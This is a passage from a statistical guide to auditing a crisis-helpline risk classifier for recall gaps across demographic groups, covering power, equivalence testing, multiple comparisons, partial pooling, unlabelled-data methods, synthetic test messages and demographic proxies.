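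If the gap divided by its standard error is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the gap is significant at the 5% level. A gap this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the two recalls were equal. Suppose the classifier caught 1,600 of 2,000 positives in the comparison group and 170 of 250 in group D. The gap is 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, the standard error is 0.031, and the ratio is 3.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

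Power is the probability that the test finds a gap of a stated size when that gap exists. Auditors usually aim for 80%. Suppose true recall is 0.85 in a very large comparison group and 0.75 in a small one. With the 50 positives in group B of the example service, power is only about 37%. With group C's ten positives, the classifier would have to miss at least five for the gap to be significant, which happens 8% of the time. In those cases the measured gap is at least 0.35, more than three times the true gap. A significant result from a very small group is therefore likely to overstate the gap.

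A result that is not significant is even less informative. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on invented patient records for 16 diseases. They measured the larger of the recall gap and the gap in false positive rates between the two groups that differed most. Between age groups, this measure averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had about 30 positives, and by their formula the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. The formula is pessimistic, partly because it assumes that both groups are as small as the smaller one. Disability gaps averaged 0.095, well below their calculated minimum of 0.17, and were still significant for all 16 diseases. Even so, the age result is not evidence that the model treats age groups equally.

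### Testing for equivalence

To show that a gap is small, the auditor must first assume that it is at least as large as the margin, then check whether the data contradict this. The standard procedure, which comes from drug regulation, uses two one-sided tests. One tests for a gap of 0.05 or more against the small group, and the other for a gap of 0.05 or more in its favour. If the auditor can rule out both at the 5% level, the recalls can be considered equivalent within the margin. The auditor can equivalently check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% at one end.

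Here are three groups, each compared with the 2,000 positives above:

| Group | Positives caught | Recall | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 170 of 250 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Gap larger than the margin |
| E | 395 of 500 | 0.79 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Equivalent |
| F | 38 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.14 | Inconclusive |

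For group E, the standard error is 0.0203. The measured gap of 0.01 is 1.97 standard errors below 0.05 and 2.96 above −0.05. Both figures exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so both tests succeed.

The difference test is not significant for either E or F. The data for E rule out a gap larger than the margin, but the data for F are compatible with a gap of 0.14. Because group F has only 12 misses, an interval built from the two groups' Wilson intervals is more reliable. It runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so the conclusion doesn't change.

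Huang and Hooker use the same three verdicts and call the third "insufficient information". They stress that it is not a pass and should lead to more data collection or another step agreed beforehand. This verdict also applies when the interval excludes zero but includes the margin, because the auditor then knows that there is a gap but not whether it is acceptable. In very large samples, a statistically significant gap can be well inside the margin, as with recalls of 0.80 and 0.79 when each group has 20,000 positives.

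In a small group, the test result depends largely on the starting assumption. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise. Only the optimist would pass group F. Singh and colleagues think the optimist's test suits outside auditors, who want to show that a model is unfair, while an organisation checking its own model may prefer the pessimist's. The pessimist's position seems right for a crisis line, since a lack of data about a group is not evidence that the group is safe. But the pessimist needs a better interval than the simple normal one that Himmelreich and colleagues use for illustration, because with that interval a group could pass on the basis of a single positive that the classifier caught.

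### How many positives the audit needs

Singh and colleagues give a sample-size formula for comparing two groups. For recall in two groups of equal size, with 80% power at the 5% level, it becomes

positives per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. To detect a difference between recall of 0.75 and 0.85, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or about 247 positives in each group. If the comparison group is very large, its recall estimate has almost no chance error, and the second term drops out. The small group then needs about 147 positives, and adding more positives from the majority can't reduce that number.

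The example service has one group C positive per 10,000 conversations. The last column of this table assumes this rate stays the same. Recall in the comparison group is 0.85 throughout.

| Recall in the small group | Gap | Positives per group, two equal groups | Positives in the small group, very large comparison group | Conversations needed for group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 70 | 45 | 450,000 |
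| 0.70 | 0.15 | 118 | 73 | 730,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 247 | 147 | 1.47 million |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 903 | 502 | 5.02 million |

Halving the gap to be detected multiplies the required number by about three and a half. If users write in repeatedly, the auditor also has to multiply these figures by the design effect.

Showing equivalence can take just as many. If recall is 0.85 in both groups and the comparison group is very large, the small group needs about 437 positives for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05. Huang and Hooker's formula gives 315, but it accounts for only one of the two one-sided tests. When the true gap is zero, both tests have to succeed, and 315 positives give a power of about 60%.

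When the auditor can choose how many conversations to take from each group, Singh and colleagues recommend sampling in proportion to the standard deviation of the metric in each group. For recalls of 0.85 and 0.75 at the same prevalence, the best split is close to equal, at 45% to 55%. Prevalence matters more. With the same recalls, if 10% of conversations are positives in the first group and 5% in the second, the second should supply about 63% of the sample. For precision, the relevant variance is precision × (1 − precision), divided by the share of conversations that the classifier flags. The table in Singh and colleagues' tutorial prints recall in place of precision in this formula, apparently by mistake.

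Their example is a model that predicts from American census data whether a person has a high income. Its recall was 0.79 for white people and 0.68 for Black people. To detect that gap of 0.11, an auditor needs 1,379 people with the best split between the two groups. Black people make up only 7% of the data, so an auditor who sampled at random would need four to five times as many people. A helpline can't control who writes to it, but it can choose which conversations to label, and should label every conversation from a small group before adding more from the majority.

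### How small a group can be

Some groups will never reach 147 positives. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the test according to the counts available. For recall, these are the numbers of positives caught and missed in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses an ordinary test of the difference in recall. If any is lower, the auditor uses a Bayesian model of the kind that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for F1, draws many pairs of recalls from it, and reports a gap if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

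Their most extreme example shows why the ordinary test is unsafe for tiny groups. It compares the rate of favourable predictions for a group of two people in census data with the rate for everyone else. The ordinary 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.204 to −0.192, a width of about one percentage point, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The bootstrap gave the same interval, but the Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488.

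A group must reach a minimum size before the test can show that it is worse off. If a model gives 90% of all people an unfavourable result, that minimum is 35 members, even if every member gets an unfavourable result. The equivalent case for recall is a classifier that misses 90% of all positives. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range of sizes below the minimum a "no-power zone".

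Most classifiers in use miss far fewer positives, and then the limit almost disappears. Suppose overall recall is 0.85 and a group has one positive, which the classifier missed. If the model's prior makes every recall equally likely, the probability that the group's true recall is 0.85 or higher falls to 0.15², or 0.0225. This is below the test's threshold of 0.025, so the test reports a gap. But if the classifier misses 15% of positives in every group, there is no gap, and the test would wrongly flag 15% of groups with a single positive. An exact binomial test is safer because it needs two misses out of two positives, or five out of ten, to report a gap. With so few positives, it can detect very low recall but not a gap of 0.10.

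### Many groups, labels and metrics

An auditor who compares eight groups on 20 labels and three metrics runs 480 tests. If there are no gaps, about 24 of those tests will be significant at the 5% level by chance. Even with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the gaps that the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.05 / number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that gap and all those ranked before it. Here are the five smallest p-values from an audit of ten groups,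 in which the other five are all above 0.10:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report five gaps. The auditor would report four with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict, but it still limits the chance of a false flag when no group has a gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that every flag is then false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of raising any flag.

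Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. With 147 positives in the small group and a very large comparison group, a single test has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.10. A Bonferroni correction lowers that to 50% for ten tests and about 14% for 480. To regain 80% power with ten tests, the small group needs 250 positives, which for group C means 2.5 million conversations.

When data are this scarce, running fewer tests is better than correcting for many. The auditor can choose a few primary comparisons in advance, such as recall for suicide risk in four groups, and correct for multiple testing only across those. The auditor can report all other results descriptively, with intervals but no claims of significance.

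An auditor who wants to list the individual groups that passed their equivalence tests needs to correct for multiple testing. The single claim that all groups passed needs no correction, because it can be wrong only if a group with a large gap passes by luck, and that group's own test already limits the chance of this to 5%. But this claim is hard to establish. If ten groups are all truly equal to the comparison group and each test has 80% power, the chance that all ten pass is only about 11%, assuming the tests are independent.

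### Why the largest gap looks too large

Many audits report the difference between the best and worst groups' scores. On average, this overstates the true gap, because sampling error tends to raise the highest measured score and lower the lowest. Suppose there are ten groups and the classifier's true recall is 0.80 in every one. The highest and lowest measured recall will differ by an average of about 0.045 with 750 positives per group, 0.17 with 50, and 0.37 with 10.

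*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) reports the same upward bias in every common summary of differences between groups, including the largest deviation from the average and the variance. In the paper's simulations, the bias grew when the same people were divided into more groups. A classifier's performance could therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands merely because the language groups are smaller.

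An auditor can find out how much spread to expect from noise alone with a short simulation:

1. Compute recall for all groups together, say 0.80.
2. For each group, draw a random number of caught positives from a binomial distribution, using the group's actual number of positives and a recall of 0.80.
3. Compute the simulated recalls and the difference between the highest and the lowest.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the simulated difference is at least as large as the real one.

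With ten groups of 50 positives each, a difference above about 0.25 would occur in roughly 5% of the runs. An observed difference of 0.20 would therefore be unremarkable, even though a chart of the ten scores would look alarming.

The variance has the advantage that its bias is easy to remove. On average, the observed variance of the group scores equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so the auditor subtracts the sampling variance. Suppose the observed variance of recall across the ten groups is 0.0050. The sampling variance is 0.80 × 0.20 / 50, or 0.0032, and subtracting it leaves 0.0018. This lowers the standard deviation between groups from 0.07 to 0.04. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the auditor sets the variance to zero. For very small groups, it is better to calculate the sampling variance from overall recall than from the group's own recall, because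 a group with perfect recall would otherwise have an estimated sampling variance of zero.

Bootstrap intervals for this variance need to be corrected for noise twice, because each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance. Their 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after they subtracted the sampling variance once. When they subtracted the noise from both sources, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time. When true performance differed between groups, the doubly corrected intervals contained the true variance 93% to 95% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for the uncorrected intervals.

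They then applied both methods to a model that predicts income from census data. Recall appeared to vary significantly across races and across age groups without the correction, but the intervals included zero with it. The evidence for a difference had come largely from noise in small groups, though the corrected result doesn't show that the model worked equally well for everyone.

### Combinations of attributes

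Combining attributes makes all of these problems worse because it produces many small groups. In the invented patient data of Roy and colleagues, the largest gaps were between combinations of race and insurance status, averaging 0.70. But the smallest combination had about three positives, and its smallest detectable gap under the formula was 1.02, which is larger than a gap can be. Roy and colleagues had no plan for testing the combinations and sensibly did not present these gaps as findings.

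One earlier method deals with the noise by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population and requiring the result to stay below a limit. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. With a limit of 0.01, the classifier would pass even if a group that makes up less than 1% of users had a recall of zero and everyone else had a recall of one. Collecting more data from the group could also turn a pass into a failure, because its share of the data would rise.

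A gap in a combined group may be only the sum of the gaps for each attribute, or it may include an effect specific to the combination. Suppose recall is 0.85 for white men, 0.80 for white women and 0.80 for Black men. If the two differences add up, recall for Black women will be 0.75. Their gap from white men is 0.10, twice that of the other two groups, but nothing specific to Black women has caused it. Rahul and Shukla (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, note that many audits of language models flag a combined group whenever its gap exceeds the gap for each attribute alone. On average, that criterion flagged 7.1% of the 738 combined groups they tested, while a test for effects beyond the sum of the single attributes flagged 3.0%.

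For Black women who write to a crisis line, a recall of 0.75 is equally harmful whether the gap is just the sum of separate race and gender gaps or includes an extra effect, so the auditor should test the total gap first. The distinction matters for the remedy, because fixing the two separate gaps would also fix an additive one. But with four groups of equal size, detecting an extra effect of 0.10 takes about four times as many positives as detecting a gap of 0.10 between women and men.

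*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the most complete method for overlapping groups. It uses bounds that hold for all groups at once to certify that the model performs well enough for a group. When flagging groups the model serves badly, it limits only the false discovery rate, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one.

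To set the bounds, the auditor resamples the whole data set many times. For each resample, the auditor computes how far every group's gap has moved from its original value, scales the movements so that the smallest groups don't dominate, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the width of every group's bound. The group of Black women includes Black women under 25, so the two groups' scores tend to move together. The bootstrap accounts for this, whereas the Bonferroni correction doesn't and is stricter than necessary.

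To decide which groups to flag, the auditor tests whether each group's gap exceeds a stated tolerance and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. Cherian and Candès prove that this also works for overlapping groups when the metric is based on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the classifier catches a positive (recall), and the score used for comparison is known. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people and all combinations of race, sex and age group. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès traced it to younger Black defendants, and they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race.

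These guarantees hold only for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 data points, bounds designed to hold for all groups 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time. With 800 or 1,600 points, they held 86% to 91% of the time. The example service has 1,000 positives from disclosers, so the bounds as a whole might be roughly right, but the bound for group C would depend on only ten conversations. The p-values are less reliable for a group this small, because they rely on the bootstrap, which gives almost no uncertainty for a perfect score. An auditor can use the method for the larger combinations and keep the exact test for the few small ones named in advance.

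## Getting more information about small groups

A service that can't get more users to answer its form can still learn more about a group like C, which has only ten positives. Labelling more of the group's conversations adds the fewest assumptions. Statistical models get more out of existing labels, but they depend on assuming that the group resembles other groups or that the classifier's scores have a predictable meaning. Test messages and close reading of errors can reveal specific faults, but neither can measure the group's recall.

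### Labelling the right conversations

Suppose the example service handles a million conversations a year and drew its 100,000 test conversations from them at random. About 1,000 of the million come from disclosers in group C, and labellers have read only 100 of those. If they read the other 900, the group should have about 100 positives instead of ten. Another 900 conversations chosen at random from the whole service would include about one from these disclosers. Labelling a hospital discharge summary can take up to ten minutes, according to *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025). At that pace, 900 conversations would take 150 hours, which is expensive but feasible.

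Pooling conversations over time adds more positives. At 100 positives a year, the group reaches the 147 needed to detect a gap of 0.10 after about eighteen months. The auditor should run the current classifier on the old conversations, because the stored outputs may come from an earlier version. Any conversation used to train the classifier should be left out. Pooling assumes that neither the users' language nor the labelling rules have changed much. The auditor can test this in the largest group by computing recall for each half-year. That test won't detect a change that affects only the small group, for example if this year's refugees come from a different country than last year's.

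Group B has about 5,000 conversations a year, which may be too many to label. The service can instead sample the likely positives more heavily and use weights to undo the effect. In this example, "suspicious" conversations are those that the classifier scored just below its threshold or that contain a word from a list of warning signs:

| Type of conversation | Conversations | Labelled | Weight | Positives found | Estimated positives |
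|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 150 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Not flagged, suspicious | 600 | 300 | 2 | 45 | 90 |
| Not flagged, not suspicious | 3,800 | 380 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 5,000 | 830 | | 146 | 500 |

Each weight is the number of conversations of that type divided by the number labelled. Estimated recall is 400 out of 500, or 0.80. Without the weights it would be 100 out of 146, or 0.68, because the labellers read a smaller share of the flagged conversations than of the suspicious ones. Unlike weights for non-response, these weights are exact, because the service chose the sampling rates. The 830 labels estimate recall about as precisely as labelling 2,000 randomly chosen conversations would. The estimate is least reliable in the third row, where a single positive represents ten. If the labellers had found three positives there, estimated recall would be 0.77.

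Labelling only what the classifier flagged is a serious mistake, because the labellers would find 100 positives, all of them flagged, and measured recall would be 1.00. A service whose staff review every flag can collect thousands of such labels and learn the classifier's precision (here 0.67) but nothing about its recall. Leaving out only the third row gives a recall of 0.82, a seemingly small error, but the error could be large for a group that describes danger in ways that neither the classifier nor the word list recognises, because most of that group's missed cases would be in that row.

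### Partial pooling

Once the service has labelled everything it can, the auditor can still use data from other groups to improve the estimate for a small group. If recall is between 0.80 and 0.90 in every large group, a recall of 0.70 is more likely to be due to chance in a group with ten positives than in one with a thousand. Partial pooling estimates a small group's score partly from its own data and partly from other groups' data.

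A simple model treats each group's true recall as a random draw from a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The estimate is then

pooled recall = (positives caught + α) / (positives + α + β)

Morina and colleagues use the same formula to smooth rates in small groups. The parameters α and β act as counts of imaginary positives that the classifier caught and missed, respectively. With α = 17 and β = 3, the average recall across groups is 0.85 and the standard deviation between groups is about 0.08. For group C, where the classifier caught seven of ten positives, pooled recall is 24 out of 30, or 0.80. The group's ten real positives count for a third of this estimate. The model gives a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.92, much narrower than the Wilson interval of 0.40 to 0.89.

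The result depends on how much the auditor believes recall varies between groups:

| Standard deviation of recall between groups | Imaginary positives | Group C's pooled recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 0.84 |

The auditor can estimate this standard deviation from the noise-corrected variance of the group scores. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give a version of partial pooling that uses the estimate directly:

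pooled recall = average recall + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (group's recall − average recall)

Here τ is the standard deviation between groups, and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's own recall. With τ = 0.08 and σ² = 0.85 × 0.15 / 10, group C's estimate keeps about a third of its distance from the average, which again gives 0.80. With only five or six groups, the estimate of τ is very uncertain. If it is zero, the formula gives every group the same recall.

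The danger is that partial pooling hides the very group the audit exists to find. Suppose the classifier's true recall in group C is 0.50 and it catches exactly half of the group's positives. With α = 17 and β = 3, the estimates are:

| Positives in the group | Caught | Group's own recall | Pooled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

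With ten positives, the model shrinks a gap of 0.35 to 0.12. Its 95% interval for recall, 0.56 to 0.87, excludes the true value of 0.50, while the Wilson interval, 0.24 to 0.76, includes it. Ten conversations are too few to outweigh the low prior probability that the model assigns to a recall of 0.50.

Partial pooling is still a good method for its usual purpose, reducing the average error over many groups. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) likewise notes that such estimates suit problems where the total error matters. But an auditor cares more about a large error in one badly served group than about small improvements in nine others. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) describes weights that pool a group less when its data look different, however precise those data are. This addresses the right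 problem, but the method is for a different kind of data, and ten positives give little evidence of whether a group is different.

Pooling can also discourage a service from collecting data, which Himmelreich and colleagues argue a fairness measure shouldn't do. In the table, the service's pooled recall for group C falls as it collects more conversations, even though the classifier stays the same, so a service that wanted to look good would stop at ten. The auditor should always print the group's own count and interval beside the pooled figure. Pooled scores are useful for deciding which groups' conversations to label next, but an auditor shouldn't pass a small group because of them.

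### Borrowing from groups that share an attribute

Simple partial pooling pulls every group's estimated score towards the same average. When groups are defined by combinations of attributes, the auditor can instead pull each estimate towards the score the group would have if the gaps for its separate attributes added up.

Herlihy and colleagues use a regression to get more information about small groups. It treats each group's score as an observation and predicts it from the group's race, gender, age band and an indicator for the exact combination. The auditor can add other features, such as the average length of the group's conversations. The regression is a lasso, which penalises large coefficients. With no penalty, it returns each group's own score, and with a very large one it returns a single average for all groups. The auditor picks a penalty in between by cross-validation, which repeatedly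 fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The method assumes that most differences come from a few attributes, but the combination indicators allow exceptions if the data support them strongly enough.

They tested the regression on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew samples of 5,000 from 73,988 admissions and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. The regression's estimates were much closer to the true values than scores computed from each group's data alone, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true value about as often as stated. Simple partial pooling was about as accurate, so the regression's main advantage is that it comes with a tested way to compute intervals.

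However, the researchers found no significant variation between groups in the false negative rate, which is the share of positives the classifier misses (1 minus recall). They attribute this to samples that were too small and warn against reading it as evidence of equal performance. The regression makes better use of the positives, but it can't make up for having so few.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) builds the same additive structure into a prior. It models a group's score as the sum of a shared effect, one effect for each attribute and one for the exact combination of attributes, all drawn from normal distributions. The method sets the sizes of these effects by minimising an estimate of its own error, so it needs no separate tuning data. It can also use results from other organisations that run the same model, and they need to share only group scores and counts. Several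 helplines that bought the same classifier could therefore improve each other's estimates without sharing any conversations.

The test of this idea used a model trained on Californian census data to predict income, and treated the other 49 states and Puerto Rico as 50 separate clients. When each client had a tenth of its data, SureMap typically halved the error compared with using each group's own score. It improved the estimates for all but two clients. In a speech-recognition test with 20 clients, it cut error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. However, the census test measured the share of wrong predictions, to which every person contributes. Recall in a group with ten positives would be harder to estimate, partly because SureMap assumes normally distributed errors, which poorly describe such small counts. Khodak and colleagues warn that the method is biased towards finding less disparity and could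 make a model look fairer than it is.

### Using conversations without labels

Comparing groups directly can take many labels. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) give an example in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* where recall is 0.95 in one group and 0.90 in the other, the smaller group has 20% of the data, and prevalence is 20%. An auditor would need 96,000 labels for a 95% chance of measuring this gap to within 0.01. They propose also using unlabelled conversations, since the classifier scores each of them.

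The auditor first uses the labelled conversations to estimate how likely a conversation with a given score is to be a positive. If 70% of the labelled conversations with a score of 0.9 are positives, an unlabelled conversation with that score counts as 0.7 of a positive. Ji and colleagues fit a separate curve from score to probability for each group and partially pool the curves' three parameters across groups.

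Suppose the classifier flagged 100 of the 900 unlabelled conversations in group C, with an average probability of being positive of 0.70, and left 800 unflagged, with an average of 0.02. The expected numbers of positives are 70 and 16, so estimated recall is 70 out of 86, or 0.81. If the true average among the unflagged conversations were 0.04, recall would be 70 out of 102, or 0.69. An error of two percentage points in the curve therefore causes a much larger error in recall, and the auditor has to estimate that part of the curve from the group's few known misses.

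Ji and colleagues tested the method on standard fairness data sets with 200 labels. For a neural network that predicts income, the average error in estimating the recall gap between women and men was 16.3 percentage points with labels alone and 4.3 with their method. For one that predicts the result of a bank's telephone marketing, the error for the gap between age groups fell from 16.8 points to 4.8. In a few cases the method did worse than labels alone. The method's intervals also became too narrow as the number of labels grew, probably because the curve had the wrong shape.

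Gao and Gronsbell show how serious this can be, using simulated data in which the meaning of a score depended on the group and on another attribute. With 400 labels, the method's 95% intervals for the recall gap contained the true value only about 70% of the time, and the estimates greatly understated the gap. With 1,000 labels, coverage fell below 40% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

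The Infairness method predicts each missing label from the classifier's score and other recorded data, such as age or insurance type. It fits a separate regression in each group and includes the classifier's yes-or-no decision among the predictors. Including the decision makes the predicted number of positives match the true number among both the flagged and the unflagged labelled conversations, apart from a small adjustment that stabilises the fit. The estimates therefore approach the true values as labels accumulate, even if the regression has the wrong form.

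They applied it to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. The variance of the estimated recall gap between white and non-white patients fell by at least 43.5%, equivalent to having 1.77 times as many labels. The same gain would make group C's ten positives worth about 18. The method needs labels from a random sample within each group, so labels from flagged conversations alone aren't enough. It also needs a reasonable number of labels. In a simulation with about 40 in the smaller group, its intervals contained the true value too rarely, as did those of the other methods.

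An organisation with several classifiers for the same task can compare their scores. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) models how all the scores behave together for positives and for negatives. On hospital records, with 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled cases, this reduced the error of subgroup performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. These figures are averages over accuracy, calibration and two ranking measures, so they don't show how well the method estimates recall. A bigger problem for an audit is that the method applies one learned relationship between scores and labels to every group. If all the classifiers give low scores to one group's real emergencies, the method will count those emergencies as negatives.

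*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines unlabelled data with partial pooling. For each group, the method averages the model's predictions on the unlabelled cases, corrects this average by the mean error on the labelled ones, and then pulls the result back towards the uncorrected average by an amount determined from the data. The proof that this amount is optimal applies as the number of groups grows very large, so it is a poor match for an audit of eight or ten groups.

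All these methods for unlabelled data require the auditor to know which group each conversation belongs to. The auditor can't use the 900,000 conversations from non-disclosers without inferring the writers' groups, which introduces its own errors. For group C, that leaves 900 unlabelled conversations, which the service could simply label. The methods are more useful for groups with too many conversations to label in full.

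### Writing test messages

Without any disclosers, the auditor can still take 500 real positives from any users, add a phrase such as "I'm trans" to each, and count how many flags change. Suppose 12 messages lose their flag and two gain one. If the phrase had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the phrase makes the classifier miss people, and the service should fix it. The test doesn't measure recall for transgender users, because most of their messages won't contain the phrase.

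Messages written from scratch can test how a classifier handles slang, spelling, mixed languages and indirect ways of expressing danger. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, abuse and psychosis. Some contain coded terms such as "unalive". A filter's score can depend heavily on the choice of messages. OpenAI's general moderation filter caught 41.9% of the crisis messages in this set but 88.2% of those in a public data set on suicide and self-harm, partly because it wasn't designed for some of the crises in the new set. A filter by Verily, which created the new messages, correctly passed 99.2% of the harmless messages in the new set but only 85.9% of those in the public one.

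Synthetic messages may also be too easy to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages were direct statements of risk, and the two clinicians who labelled the whole set reached a kappa of 0.99, compared with 0.731 in the check of real chats at Sahar. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of direct statements and 50% of indirect ones. Its recall is 0.91 on a test set with 91% direct statements, but 0.77 in a group whose members write indirectly 40% of the time. The auditor can calculate the second figure only by learning from the group's real conversations how often its members write indirectly.

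Volunteers from the group will probably write more realistic messages than a language model, which may fall back on stereotypes. But volunteers aren't in crisis when they write, and those who have been in crisis may find the task distressing. Both kinds of message are best used as a list of things the classifier must handle. If it misses 40 of 50 messages that contain a common slang word for suicide, the service should fix that whether the word appears in 1% of real messages or 20%.

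### Reading the errors with members of the group

Group C has only three missed positives, so an auditor can read them all. Reviewers who belong to the group may recognise a religious phrase, a joke or a reference that the labellers and developers didn't understand. They should also read the seven positives the classifier caught, because a phrase that appears equally often in both sets doesn't explain the misses. If possible, they should note what is unusual in each conversation before learning which ones the classifier missed. The service has to remove names and places before the review, but in a small community a reviewer might still recognise the writer.

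Three conversations can't show how common a problem is, and a careful reader can find a pattern in almost any three texts. But the auditor can test a suspected pattern on other data. Suppose two of the three missed users wrote that they wanted to "go home to God". The auditor can search all million conversations for the phrase, including those from users who never answered the form. If the search finds 60 conversations, labellers can read them all. If 45 are positives and the classifier caught 15 of those, its recall for messages with this phrase is 0.33, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.48. This isn't group C's recall, because other people use the phrase and most of the group's messages don't contain it. But the service would now have 30 missed emergencies with a known cause, and it could retrain the classifier to catch them.

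## Inferring the demographics that users did not give

An auditor can try to guess the missing answers. If 1% of the 9,000 positives from non-disclosers in the example service come from group C, correct guesses would add 90 positives to the group's ten. A guessed attribute used in place of a disclosed one is called a proxy, and large companies already use them. Meta, for example, estimates race from American postcodes, according to *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022). But wrong guesses can create, hide or reverse a performance gap, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

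### How a proxy model works

The best-known proxy model, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a surname and an address. Suppose 20% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 80% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname and address, the odds of being Black are 20 × 4 to 80, which is a probability of 50%. The calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. An American regulator used this method in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

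A crisis line often has no surname or address, so it has to infer a user's demographics from the text of the conversation. It can train a model on the conversations of users who disclosed their demographics and then apply it to everyone else, or it can ask a large language model to guess.

Either way, each user gets a probability for each group, and the auditor can use it in two ways. Thresholding puts each user in the likeliest group, sometimes leaving out users whose probability is below a cut-off such as 0.8. Weighting counts every user partly in each group:

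weighted recall = sum of the probabilities of the caught positives / sum of the probabilities of all positives

The demographic probabilities have to be accurate for positives at this service, but census figures describe the residents of an area, who may differ from the people there who text a helpline in a crisis.

### The same data, four different gaps

Suppose a helpline knows only which region each phone number comes from. In the east, 70% of the positives come from group G and 30% from group H, and in the west the shares are reversed. Each region has 1,000 positives, and the classifier catches 840 in the east and 760 in the west.

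Thresholding treats everyone in the east as G and everyone in the west as H, so recall is 0.84 for G and 0.76 for H, a gap of 0.08. Weighting gives G a recall of (0.7 × 840 + 0.3 × 760) / 1,000, or 0.816, and H a recall of 0.784, a gap of 0.032. But the counts are compatible with very different truths:

| What happens inside each region | Recall for G | Recall for H | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
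| The classifier treats G and H alike | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.032 |
| It catches 90% of G and 70% of H | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| All the misses are in H | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All the misses are in G | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

Thresholding overstates the gap in the first row and understates it in the second. Weighting gives the correct gap only in the first row, because it assumes that recall is the same for everyone with the same proxy value.

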